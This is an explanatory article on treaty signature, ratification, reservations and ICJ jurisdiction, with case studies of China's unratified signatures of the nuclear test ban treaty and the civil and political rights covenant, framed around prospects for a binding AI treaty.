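# China's unratified treaty signatures and refusal of compulsory dispute settlement, and what they suggest for a binding AI treaty

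## What do signing, ratifying and reserving commit a state to?

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, but has ratified neither. When it joins a treaty, it regularly refuses provisions that would let another state take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. Both practices matter to whether a binding AI treaty is realistic, because China is among the leading AI developers.

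International law permits a state to sign a treaty without ratifying it and to refuse compulsory dispute settlement. A fairly small body of rules determines what a signature alone commits a state to and what the state avoids by refusing a court's jurisdiction. Most of these rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states negotiated in 1969 and which entered into force in 1980 (text in UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980).

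### From text to binding treaty

The states negotiating a treaty first adopt its text, either by unanimous consent or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote. Adoption settles the wording but does not commit any state to follow it.

The text then opens for signature. A signature alone can bind a state, and in two-party treaties it often still does. Large multilateral treaties nearly always require ratification as well, and lawyers call the signature that comes before it "simple". *Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011) traces this two-step practice to the American and French revolutions. An envoy could commit a king, but not a republic whose legislature had a say in treaties. The United States spent much of the nineteenth century reminding other governments that its signature was not a promise to ratify. Jurists long disagreed about whether signing created a duty to ratify, but the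 modern view is that it does not.

Signing still marks the end of a negotiation and shows other governments that the executive approves of the result. It can also give a state access to meetings. Signatories of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, may observe the meetings of its parties. But such a signature expresses little more than what the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes as a willingness to continue the treaty-making process.

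The United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties explains that the interval between signing and ratifying gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, decides whether to ratify major treaties.

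In international law, a government ratifies a multilateral treaty when it deposits a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. Newspapers tend to use "ratification" for the legislature's earlier vote, but the state has not consented to be bound until the instrument is deposited. A state that never signed can usually consent in one step, by accession, though some treaties restrict the timing. The test-ban treaty allows accession only after it has entered into force.

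Entry into force is the last stage, and a treaty can set its own conditions for it. If it sets none, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States plus forty other states. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. These duties do not apply to a signatory that has not ratified the treaty.

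Bradley points out that this can be abused. A government can take part in the drafting, win concessions, sign, and never join, leaving the states that do join with a text it helped shape. If the entry-into-force clause names the indispensable states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did, the treaty doesn't bind the others until those states have ratified it. But any named state can then block the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying.

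### What a signatory owes in the meantime

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same obligation applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided entry into force is not unduly delayed.

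Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, treats Article 18 as customary law, which would make it binding even on states outside the Convention. Bradley was more cautious, noting that some commentators saw the rule as an innovation when it was drafted, but also that the United States, which is not a party to the Convention, appears to accept it as custom. Customary status matters for older treaties, such as the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, because the Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them.

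What the duty forbids is much less settled. "Defeat" appears nowhere else in the Convention, and the drafters left no test for it, only examples, many of them from a 1935 Harvard research project. In one, a state signs a promise to demilitarise a border zone and then builds fortifications there before ratifying. In another, a state agrees to deliver the output of a forest and then destroys the forest. In both cases, the signatory changes the facts so that later performance becomes impossible or worthless.

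Bradley draws a narrow rule from them and from the drafting history. The first of the four jurists who led the drafting thought the duty was only moral. The second accepted a legal duty not to act in bad faith by deliberately depriving the other side of what it had bargained for. On this reading, a signatory need not comply even with a treaty's most important provisions; it must only avoid destroying the value of the bargain before the treaty takes effect. The duty therefore requires little of signatories to human rights treaties. Imprisoning a critic before ratification, for example, does not make it harder for the signatory or any other state to perform the treaty afterward.

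Arms control is harder to fit into the narrow reading. During the drafting, the Polish jurist Manfred Lachs gave the example of several countries that sign a treaty to reduce their armed forces, one of which then enlarges its own. He thought this would breach the duty because it destroys the assumption on which the others agreed. Rydberg cites a broader argument about the Chemical Weapons Convention, that its signatories had to observe most of its basic prohibitions even before it entered into force. Applied to treaties in general, that argument would give a signature much of the effect of ratification, which is hard to reconcile with the word "defeat" and with the drafters' refusal to demand compliance. The narrow reading is better supported, but even under that reading, a state may breach the duty if its build-up undoes what the others were promised.

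Courts have not resolved the matter. In 1926 the ICJ's predecessor expressly left open whether signatories owed any such duty. Two years later a Greek-Turkish arbitral tribunal held a Turkish seizure of property invalid because Turkey had already signed a peace treaty. But Turkey was a party by the time of the decision, so the case offers little guidance on a state that never ratifies. Rydberg reports that no court or tribunal has ever found a violation of Article 18 itself. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, find it as uncertain what would follow from a breach as what would count as one.

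A signatory can end the duty by announcing that it will not join. The clearest way is to send a letter to the depositary. The United States did this in May 2002 for the Rome Statute, which it had signed in December 2000, and Sudan did the same in 2008. Commentators called the American letter an "unsigning", although the signature stayed in the UN's records with a footnote. Other cases are less clear. The Bush administration said many times that it would not take part in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, but it never sent a formal notice. After the US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to some of the other signatories, including China and Russia, assuring them that the United States would keep meeting its obligations as a signatory.

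A state that signs a treaty and then stays silent about ratifying it probably still has a signatory's duty. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988, so forty years without ratification doesn't prove that a state has decided against a treaty. Bradley thinks it might make sense to give signatures an expiry date, after which other states would stop relying on them, but no general rule of that kind exists.

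States that want firmer commitments before a treaty enters into force can agree to apply all or part of it provisionally. The provisions they choose then bind them as if the treaty were in force, until they give notice that they will not become parties.

### Joining with an exception

A reservation is a statement that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. A statement that excludes a clause is a reservation even if the state calls it a "declaration". A state that makes a reservation when signing must confirm it when it ratifies.

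Articles 19 to 21 of the Convention set default rules on reservations, which a treaty can replace with its own. Under Article 19, a state may make any reservation unless the treaty forbids it or allows only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 20, a reservation that the treaty expressly authorises does not need other states' acceptance. Otherwise each state decides for itself whether to accept, and one that raises no objection within twelve months of notification (or by the date it joins, if later) counts as having accepted. Stricter rules apply to the founding treaties of international organisations, and to treaties among a few states that all depend on full application, where every party must accept the reservation.

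Article 21 makes the effect reciprocal. If C excludes a provision, neither A nor C can hold the other to it. C's reservation changes nothing between A and B.

Objecting to a reservation does little to undo it. Suppose that A objects to C's reservation but still accepts C as a treaty partner. The provision concerned then does not apply between them "to the extent of the reservation". If that provision gives a court jurisdiction, this is the result C wanted. To get a different one, A would have to declare that the whole treaty does not apply between them, and so lose C's other promises under it.

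### Why the court needs consent

Unlike a domestic court, the ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Every UN member is a party to the court's Statute, but that alone does not count as consent. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) traces the rule to the freedom of states to choose how they settle their disputes, so a government that prefers to negotiate may do so indefinitely. Arbitration, in which the tribunal is usually set up for the particular dispute, also requires consent, and an arbitral award is as binding as a judgment.

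Article 36 of the Statute, which Tomuschat (2019), in *Article 36*, sets out in full, leaves states three main ways to consent.

The first way to accept the court's jurisdiction is to consent to it for a single case. Two states sign a special agreement that defines their dispute and refers it to the court. Occasionally a state files a case without any basis for jurisdiction, and the other state agrees to let the court hear it.

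States can also consent to a court's or tribunal's jurisdiction through a treaty. A dispute settlement clause, called a "compromissory clause" when it gives a court or tribunal jurisdiction, typically covers only disputes about the interpretation or application of that treaty. A state that joins without a reservation to the clause consents in advance, so another party can later bring a case without asking for its consent again. This is called compulsory jurisdiction, even though the state chose to accept it. A few treaties, such as the Pact of Bogotá among Latin American states, exist only to settle disputes and cover legal disputes in general.

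The broadest form of consent is a declaration under the Optional Clause, Article 36(2). The state accepts the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes in general with any other state that has made the same declaration. The clause was a compromise between smaller states that wanted compulsory jurisdiction for everyone and great powers that wanted to choose case by case. Governments can attach reservations to their declarations, and most keep the right to change or withdraw the declarations at any time.

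Most of the court's cases rest on consent given in advance. Vermeer and Akande counted 150 contentious cases up to December 2019. In 111 of them, one state began the case by relying on consent the other had already given, while 18 came by special agreement. Of the 111, 59 invoked a clause in a treaty on a particular subject, 53 the Optional Clause and 30 a general dispute settlement treaty, with some invoking more than one. A state that avoids all three has closed off the usual routes to the court.

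### Four kinds of clause

How much a treaty clause demands depends on whether a state can join the treaty without it.

| Type of clause | Position of a state that joins and does nothing more | Can it join and avoid the court? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids reservations | Accepts jurisdiction | No | Refugee Convention, 1951 |
| Silent on reservations | Accepts jurisdiction | Usually, under the default rules | Genocide Convention, 1948 |
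| Opt-out | Accepts jurisdiction | Yes, by a reservation that the treaty expressly allows | Convention against Torture, 1984 |
| Opt-in | Does not accept jurisdiction | Yes, by doing nothing | Minamata Convention on Mercury, 2013 |

Treaties that don't say whether states may opt out of the dispute clause cause the most legal argument, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has upheld reservations to the clause in the Genocide Convention. Clauses that expressly allow an opt-out often require other steps before a case can go to court. Under the Convention against Torture, the two sides must first try to negotiate, and then one may ask for arbitration. Either may go to the ICJ only if they cannot agree within six months on how to organise the arbitration. Other treaties let states opt in to compulsory settlement, either by making a declaration, as in the Minamata Convention, or by joining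 a separate protocol, as with the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations.

Vermeer and Akande found that since the 1970s almost every new clause giving the ICJ compulsory jurisdiction in treaties deposited with the UN has been opt-out or opt-in. The choice between the two matters because few governments opt in. Only four of the 34 parties to a 1998 protocol on heavy-metal pollution had done so. Many treaties have none of the four types of clause. No disarmament treaty in the sample gave the ICJ compulsory jurisdiction, even as an option, and neither does the covenant on civil and political rights. So fear of being sued at the ICJ under the treaties themselves can't explain China's two best-known unratified signatures.

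### Three states and one clause

Suppose a treaty requires its parties to tell one another within three days about any serious accident involving an advanced AI system. Its dispute settlement clause lets any party take another to the ICJ over the treaty, but the treaty expressly allows reservations to that clause. States A and B ratify without a reservation. State C ratifies with a reservation that excludes the clause. None of the three has accepted the court's jurisdiction outside this treaty, whether by an Optional Clause declaration or in some other way.

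Suppose state B hides an accident. State A can bring a case on its own, and B cannot stop it by saying it would rather negotiate. B could likewise sue A if A hid an accident.

Suppose C now hides one. C has broken the treaty, because its reservation removed only the clause on disputes and left the three-day rule in force, but neither A nor B can take C to the court. A and B can protest, demand the information and raise the matter at meetings of the parties. If the breach is serious enough to count as "material", the other parties may suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement. They can also invite C to accept the court's jurisdiction for this one dispute, but C can decline.

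The reservation also disadvantages C. If A conceals an accident whose effects reach C's territory, C cannot sue A, however strong its case. An objection by A or B would not change this, since the treaty authorised the reservation.

Under an opt-in clause, the three governments could end up in the same position, but A and B would each have to file a declaration, while C would not have to do anything. If the treaty instead forbade reservations to the clause, C would have to either accept the court or stay out of the treaty, and if it stayed out, it would not owe A and B any report.

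## Why has China not ratified the nuclear test ban?

China helped to write the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Thirty years later the government still supports the treaty in its statements but has said little about why it has not ratified, so its reasons have to be inferred from its negotiating record, the order of events and its conduct since. This evidence suggests that China saw no reason to ratify before the United States did and lost very little by waiting. But it also fits a wish to keep the option of nuclear testing, and in 2026 US officials alleged that China had already tested in secret. If they are right, that wish is a much better explanation for the delay.

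### What China wanted from the negotiations

Talks on the test ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's CISAC, they were the first important negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China attended from beginning to end. China came to the talks with far less test data than the two largest nuclear powers, and it kept testing while it negotiated. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Nikitin 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, lists totals of 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union, 210 for France and 45 each for Britain and China.

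The Acronym Institute, a British group that reported on the talks as they happened, recorded early Chinese demands that went well beyond testing, including provisions on security assurances, peaceful uses of nuclear energy and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China also wanted to prohibit any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy", while the other four nuclear powers still hoped to keep very small explosions. China sought the stricter ban because it feared that it lacked the technology to run such small tests. France, Britain and the United States gave up on allowing small explosions in 1995 and accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

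China fought longest for peaceful nuclear explosions, meaning blasts for purposes such as mining or excavation. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried and abandoned them. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a potentially useful technology. Nearly every other delegation disagreed, because a device built for a peaceful explosion is essentially the same as a bomb. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the talks by an observer who followed them in Geneva, most delegations first thought the demand was a bargaining chip, but grew less sure as China kept putting effort and prestige into it.

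On 6 June 1996 Sha announced that China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada then worked out a compromise with the Chinese delegation. Under it, any party may ask a review conference, which can meet every ten years, to consider allowing such explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it recommends an amendment, which must also be adopted by consensus. A single objector can stop the process at either stage, so China got a provision on peaceful explosions but in practice gave up its demand that they be allowed.

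The other issue Sha treated as make-or-break was on-site inspection, which would send an international team into a state suspected of testing. China wanted inspections to be hard to launch, but Johnson reports that it made significant concessions here too. The final text allows an inspection if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it.

China's bargaining over inspection rules in 1996 suggests that it thought the treaty might one day bind it. Otherwise, it would have had little reason to bargain so hard. India, by contrast, demanded in the same months that the treaty wait for a ten-year timetable for complete nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers were never going to accept. Many negotiators concluded that India was preparing a justification for staying out.

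China carried out its forty-fifth and last declared test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium the same day. The moratorium took effect on 30 July, according to China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an anniversary article in the state press. India would not accept the treaty text in Geneva, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that China signed second, after the United States, the host country.

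### Forty-four vetoes

The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Any one of the 44 can therefore block it by not ratifying, however many other states do. The requirement never lapses, and the states that have ratified cannot vote to waive it. They can only hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, and Nikitin counted nine by 2015.

Sha told Heilmann (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that the negotiators drew the list of 44 states from the International Atomic Energy Agency's data on nuclear capabilities. But they mainly wanted to bind the five recognised nuclear powers and three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan). In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that covered only those eight. India and Israel objected that it singled them out, Arab governments feared that it would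 legitimise Israel's nuclear status, and China joined India in calling it discriminatory. A longer list caused less offence but gave a veto to dozens of states that nobody was worried about.

Several delegations saw the danger and proposed ways around it. Australia suggested letting each ratifying state waive the requirement for itself, as a 1967 Latin American treaty had allowed, and later took up an American idea for a conference that could waive it for everyone. Austria proposed letting states that had ratified meet after two years and apply the treaty provisionally. The United States opposed Austria's plan, arguing that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to get inspectors into an uncooperative country.

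China was among the states that opposed such an escape. Senior Dutch officials told Johnson that China and Russia heavily influenced the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker. Both countries insisted that they would reject any draft of his that did not require ratification by the five nuclear powers and the three outsiders. Under his May 1996 draft, the treaty could not enter into force until the states that would host key parts of the monitoring network had ratified it. China and Pakistan quickly endorsed the clause. India called the pressure coercive and withdrew its stations from the network in June. The list of 44 states came later and preserved the veto.

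China was concerned about India. China wanted to count as an equal among the five powers without allowing India the same status or the freedom to become a serious nuclear competitor. Sha later confirmed that binding the three outsiders was a very important objective, but he never called it a condition for signing, as he had done for inspections and peaceful explosions. China is therefore partly responsible for the rule that its own ratification is now not enough to bring the treaty into force.

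Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Outside these nine states, support is close to universal, with 178 ratifications by February 2026. Even if China ratified, the treaty could not enter into force until the other eight did too.

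### From the Senate's rejection to the thirtieth anniversary

President Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in September 1997. The Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee called it "scarcely more than a sham" as a tool against proliferation and gave it low priority. When Democrats pressed for a vote, the Republican leadership granted one at short notice. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 in favour, 51 against and one voting "present", far short of the two-thirds needed. The Bush administration opposed ratification. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but by 2016 his administration had not pressed for a vote.

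Other nuclear powers did not wait. Britain and France ratified in 1998, and Russia in 2000, the year after the Senate's vote.

China's government referred the treaty to the National People's Congress, which has not approved it. Neither the Foreign Ministry's account of the signature nor Sha's later writing gives a date for the referral or describes any debate. The delay is hard to interpret partly because there is no public record comparable to the speeches and vote count from the Clinton administration's failed attempt at ratification.

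The government's official position was instead a standard phrase. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) states that "The Chinese Government will continue to promote the ratification," and mentions a national agency that prepares for carrying out the treaty. The phrase commits the government to an effort without setting a date. It also suggests that someone else has to be persuaded, although the Communist Party leads both the government and the legislature, and its leaders could almost certainly have the treaty ratified if they wanted to.

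Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023 but remains a signatory. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin foreign-policy institute, explains the withdrawal as an attempt to put Russia on an equal footing with the United States, which had never ratified. The withdrawal left all three of the largest nuclear powers, including China, as signatories without a standing ratification.

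At the thirtieth anniversary, China emphasized its record. CCTV News' *外交部：中国始终践行自卫防御核战略 不参加任何形式核军备竞赛* (2026) reports a 30 July answer by the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who said that China had kept its moratorium for thirty years, firmly supported the treaty's purposes and its early entry into force, and was actively advancing domestic preparations for implementing it. As reported, she did not mention ratification. The *China Daily* article gave nearly the same list and also left out ratification. A single press answer is thin evidence of a change in policy, but preparing to implement a treaty is a smaller commitment than promoting its ratification, and a government close to ratifying could have used the anniversary to say so.

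### What China does without having ratified

Sha defended China's conduct in his 2016 interview. He said the treaty was "in reality enforced" for all five nuclear powers because they had all stopped testing, even though China and the US Senate had not ratified it. He thought the danger that one of them would break the commitment was "rather small".

Much of the record supports him. China has declared no test since July 1996. In September 2016, it joined the other four powers in stating that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). China has therefore publicly accepted that a test would breach its interim obligation as a signatory, which removes most of the doubt about what that obligation forbids under this treaty.

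China also takes part in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which the treaty set up. The CTBTO already provisionally runs a worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radioactivity monitoring stations. Sha put the number of stations in China at twelve. Five of them were certified within a single year, according to *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation*, an opinion piece from the state broadcaster CGTN. *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (Global Times, 2025) reports that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, credited China with actively advancing certification. Both are Chinese state outlets, but Floyd had no obvious reason to flatter China. China also helps to pay for the CTBTO. SWP noted that the American contribution for 2026 was still outstanding in August of that year.

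China's record on sharing data is less favourable. A 2020 US State Department report accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to data from seismic sensors on its territory, according to PISM (2026), a Polish institute of international affairs. A station helps verify the ban only if its data reaches the CTBTO in Vienna. China and Russia also turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. None of the cooperation China has offered would let outsiders examine its own test site at Lop Nur, in the far west of the country. The treaty would allow inspections there, but only after it enters into force.

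### The allegations of secret testing

The United States began to voice suspicions about Chinese nuclear testing publicly in 2019. That year the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency said that China might be preparing a low-yield test at Lop Nur, and a State Department report raised concerns about tests in 2018. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, citing Russian and Chinese tests. Both countries denied testing. The US energy secretary soon played down the announcement, and no American nuclear test had followed by September 2026.

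On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a "yield-producing" test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling" (Michigan Public, 2026), which means exploding the bomb inside a large underground cavity. The cavity absorbs part of the shock, so distant seismometers record a much weaker signal.

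Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd replied that his organisation's network had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test, and that further analysis had not changed that result. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese institute, quotes both this statement and a fuller one of 17 February. The second statement, from CTBTO (2026), added that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions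 equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The two events were far below that level, and Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, rejected the charge on 11 February. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), he argues that Floyd's first statement showed the charge to be "completely groundless" and accuses Washington of inventing a pretext to test. The evidence does not support that conclusion, because a network that cannot reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes cannot rule out a smaller Chinese one.

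The State Department estimated that the signal matched an ordinary, fully coupled explosion of about 10 tons. According to SWP, decoupling can weaken a signal by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so any decoupled explosion would have had a true yield of 200 to 400 tons or more. That would be much too large for the experiments the treaty permits, in which no self-sustaining chain reaction takes place. SWP also sees the double signal as support for the American account, with the explosion causing the first signal and the collapse of the cavity causing the second 12 seconds later.

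This reasoning has two weaknesses. The estimate of 200 to 400 tons assumes decoupling, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without that assumption, a conventional blast of a few tons fits the signal just as well. The collapse theory requires both events to have come from the same cavity, but the CTBTO's published coordinates put them roughly 60 kilometres apart. Estimated positions for such faint events can be badly wrong, so the distance does not refute the theory, but it does not support it either. Yeaw himself spoke of one explosion.

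SWP concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, but it takes the charge seriously partly because China has not given a convincing alternative explanation. Satellite images also give some grounds for suspicion, because they show new tunnels, boreholes and storage for high explosives at Lop Nur between 2020 and 2024. But the American and Russian sites show similar construction, and all three countries can use such facilities for permitted experiments. In October 2026 the head of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty, called the charge unconfirmed and the civilian seismic data inconclusive (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

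The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", which is part of the difficulty. The five nuclear powers all understand the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. But it is technically hard to say exactly where such a reaction begins, as CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* points out, and the negotiators chose not to specify it. A very small test can also have a modest purpose, such as checking that a warhead will not go off by accident, although 200 tons or more would be a large yield for that purpose.

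On 30 September 2026, the American government set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to recognise decoupled nuclear blasts (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*). An inspection team at Lop Nur could look for radioactive traces and for the cavity. But no team can go there under the treaty until China and its accuser, the United States, have ratified it, along with seven other states.

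### Testing the explanations

Sha gave the best-known explanation for the delay in *US can untie the nuclear knot* (Sha, 2014). He attributes the hesitation of the National People's Congress to American behaviour and writes that if the United States ratified, China "would definitely follow". Events since 1999 are consistent with this explanation, and Russia's decision in 2023 to withdraw its ratification shows that another great power can resent being bound when its rival is not.

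China did not ratify the treaty in the three years between signing it and the Senate's vote, even though the US president supported ratification. China may already have been waiting for the Senate's decision, which would have been reasonable, but the Senate's rejection cannot have started the delay. Russia ratified in 2000, which shows that the rejection did not force a nuclear rival of the United States to hold back. Sha also offered his promise as a personal conviction. It does not bind the government, and it remains untested because the United States has not ratified.

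A second possibility is that China wants to be able to test again. Modern weapons laboratories check warhead designs with computer models, which they calibrate with data from past explosions. China has data from 45 tests, recorded with poorer instruments than the Americans used. SWP says China's arsenal has recently grown from 300 to 600 warheads and cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. If China develops new designs for this larger force, new test data would be more valuable.

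That growth could explain why China has not ratified lately, but it is too recent to explain why China did not ratify in 1998 or 2005. The account is also open to a legal objection, because ratifying would take away very little of China's freedom to test while the treaty is not in force. China already accepts that a test would breach its interim obligation. Even a treaty in force would let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The main effect of ratifying would be to make testing more politically damaging than it is for a state that has only signed.

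There is good evidence in the negotiating record that China distrusts inspections. Its refusal to send observers to Nevada is consistent with this, since accepting might have led to a request for a return visit. But the timing again fits poorly. China accepted the inspection rules when it signed, and its ratification would not lead to inspections at Lop Nur while the treaty still needs eight other states to ratify before it takes effect. Until those states begin to ratify, China has little reason to fear ratifying, though its distrust could still be a reason not to help the treaty along.

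The remaining explanation is that China loses nothing by delaying. It already has most of what the treaty offers. The United States has not tested since 1992, China takes part in the CTBTO's work, and anyone who criticizes the missing ratifications has to criticize the United States too. This explains well why China has felt no urgency for thirty years. It does not explain why China has passed up the diplomatic credit of ratifying, which would also have few drawbacks. China must have some further motive, most likely that it can trade its ratification for an American one, or for pressure on India.

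China's wish not to ratify before the United States, together with how little China loses by delaying, fits the whole period since 1996 with the fewest exceptions. A wish to test fits the present better than the early years. If a 2020 test were confirmed, that ranking would change, because a government that was secretly testing would have a reason to avoid a treaty with inspections whatever the United States did.

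American ratification would be the clearest test of China's reasons for not ratifying, but it is not expected. If the Senate approved the treaty and China ratified within a year or two, Sha would have been right. If China instead set new conditions, especially on inspections, that would suggest it had been using the United States as an excuse.

China could also answer the question sooner and on its own. The Standing Committee could approve the treaty now, and the government could withhold the instrument of ratification until the United States deposited its own. If China's only objection were to going first, it would lose nothing by doing this, and the next move would be entirely up to Washington. China's failure to do so in thirty years counts somewhat against its official reason, though inertia might also explain the delay.

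Access to the test sites would bear more directly on the suspicion of secret testing. According to the Arms Control Association, Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments. They could do this without ratifying anything first. If China accepted, secret testing and a deep aversion to inspectors would both seem less likely. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a weak nuclear power may want to hide how little it has as much as what it is doing. But if China refused fully reciprocal terms, "waiting for the United States" would poorly explain that choice.

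## Why has the covenant on civil and political rights stayed unratified?

Waiting for another country cannot explain why China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant has been in force since 1976, and the United States ratified it in 1992. By 2013, 167 of the UN's 193 members were parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ratification of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2013), an open letter from the New York advocacy group to Xi Jinping. Unlike the test ban treaty, the covenant would bind China three months after China deposited its instrument of ratification, whatever other states did.

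The obstacles to ratification are domestic. Several of the covenant's articles conflict with Chinese law or practice, and the articles on freedom of association and elections conflict with the Communist Party's monopoly on power. Until about 2012, the government was reducing some of the lesser conflicts. Since then it has done less to reduce them, and its statements about ratification have become vaguer.

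### What the covenant requires, and why China signed

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* protects people against their own government. Article 9 forbids arbitrary detention and entitles detainees to have a court rule on whether their detention is lawful. Article 14 requires a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. Articles 19, 21 and 22 protect expression, peaceful assembly and association, and Article 25 gives citizens the right to vote and stand in genuine periodic elections. Governments may restrict speech, assembly and association by law, but only where necessary for purposes such as national security or public order.

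The Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, reviews reports from the parties and publishes recommendations. It cannot impose penalties, and it hears complaints from individuals only against states that have joined a separate protocol. Ratification would therefore expose China to regular criticism but not to court rulings.

China signed the covenant on 5 October 1998, after a bargain with Western governments, which had often backed resolutions against China at the UN Commission on Human Rights in Geneva. Human Rights Watch wrote that day that Britain had led the European Union in dropping its criticism there earlier that year, in exchange for a Chinese pledge to sign. The Clinton administration also gave up its effort in Geneva and lobbied for months for China to sign before Clinton's visit in June, but China did not. The signing date became public a week beforehand, when Foreign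 Minister Tang Jiaxuan met Clinton at the White House, and Tony Blair was due in Beijing the day after the signing. Sidney Jones, Asia director of Human Rights Watch, said that China's promise had "bought international silence on its human rights practices".

The decision to sign also had a domestic side. *China's Pragmatic Approach to International Human Rights Law* (Liu, Xian and Li, 2024) describes the 1996 revision of China's Criminal Procedure Law as largely an effort to conform to international standards, which helped prepare for signing. The bargain therefore explains the timing of the signature better than the decision to sign. Because of the bargain, China had also received much of its diplomatic reward by the time it signed, so it had less to gain from ratifying.

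### What the government has said since

Wen Jiabao, premier from 2003 to 2013, made the firmest promises to ratify. The first came in May 2004, two months after China added a sentence on human rights to its constitution. That December, the Foreign Ministry announced a working group to study and promote ratification. The CECC, a US congressional commission, suspected a connection with China's campaign against the EU's arms embargo in *China Announces Formation of "Working Group" on Ratification of the ICCPR* (2004). The EU kept the embargo. Wen repeated his promise in March 2008, five months before the Beijing Olympics, as reported in China Daily's *China to ratify treaty 'soon'* (2008).

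Most later statements come from the Universal Periodic Review, in which the UN Human Rights Council examines each UN member's record every four or five years. The government under review submits a report, then replies to other governments' recommendations.

| Occasion | What the government said about ratifying |
|---|---|
| Wen, May 2004 | China is preparing to ratify "as soon as possible" |
| Wen, March 2008 | China will ratify as soon as possible and is trying to make its laws consistent with international law |
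| Report for the 2009 review | Legislative, judicial and administrative reforms will "create the conditions for the early ratification" |
| Report for the 2013 review | Administrative and judicial reforms are continuing steadily, in preparation for ratifying |
| Report for the 2018 review | The same |
| Report for the 2024 review | Nothing |
| Replies in the 2024 review | The date "depends on when the relevant conditions in China are in place" |

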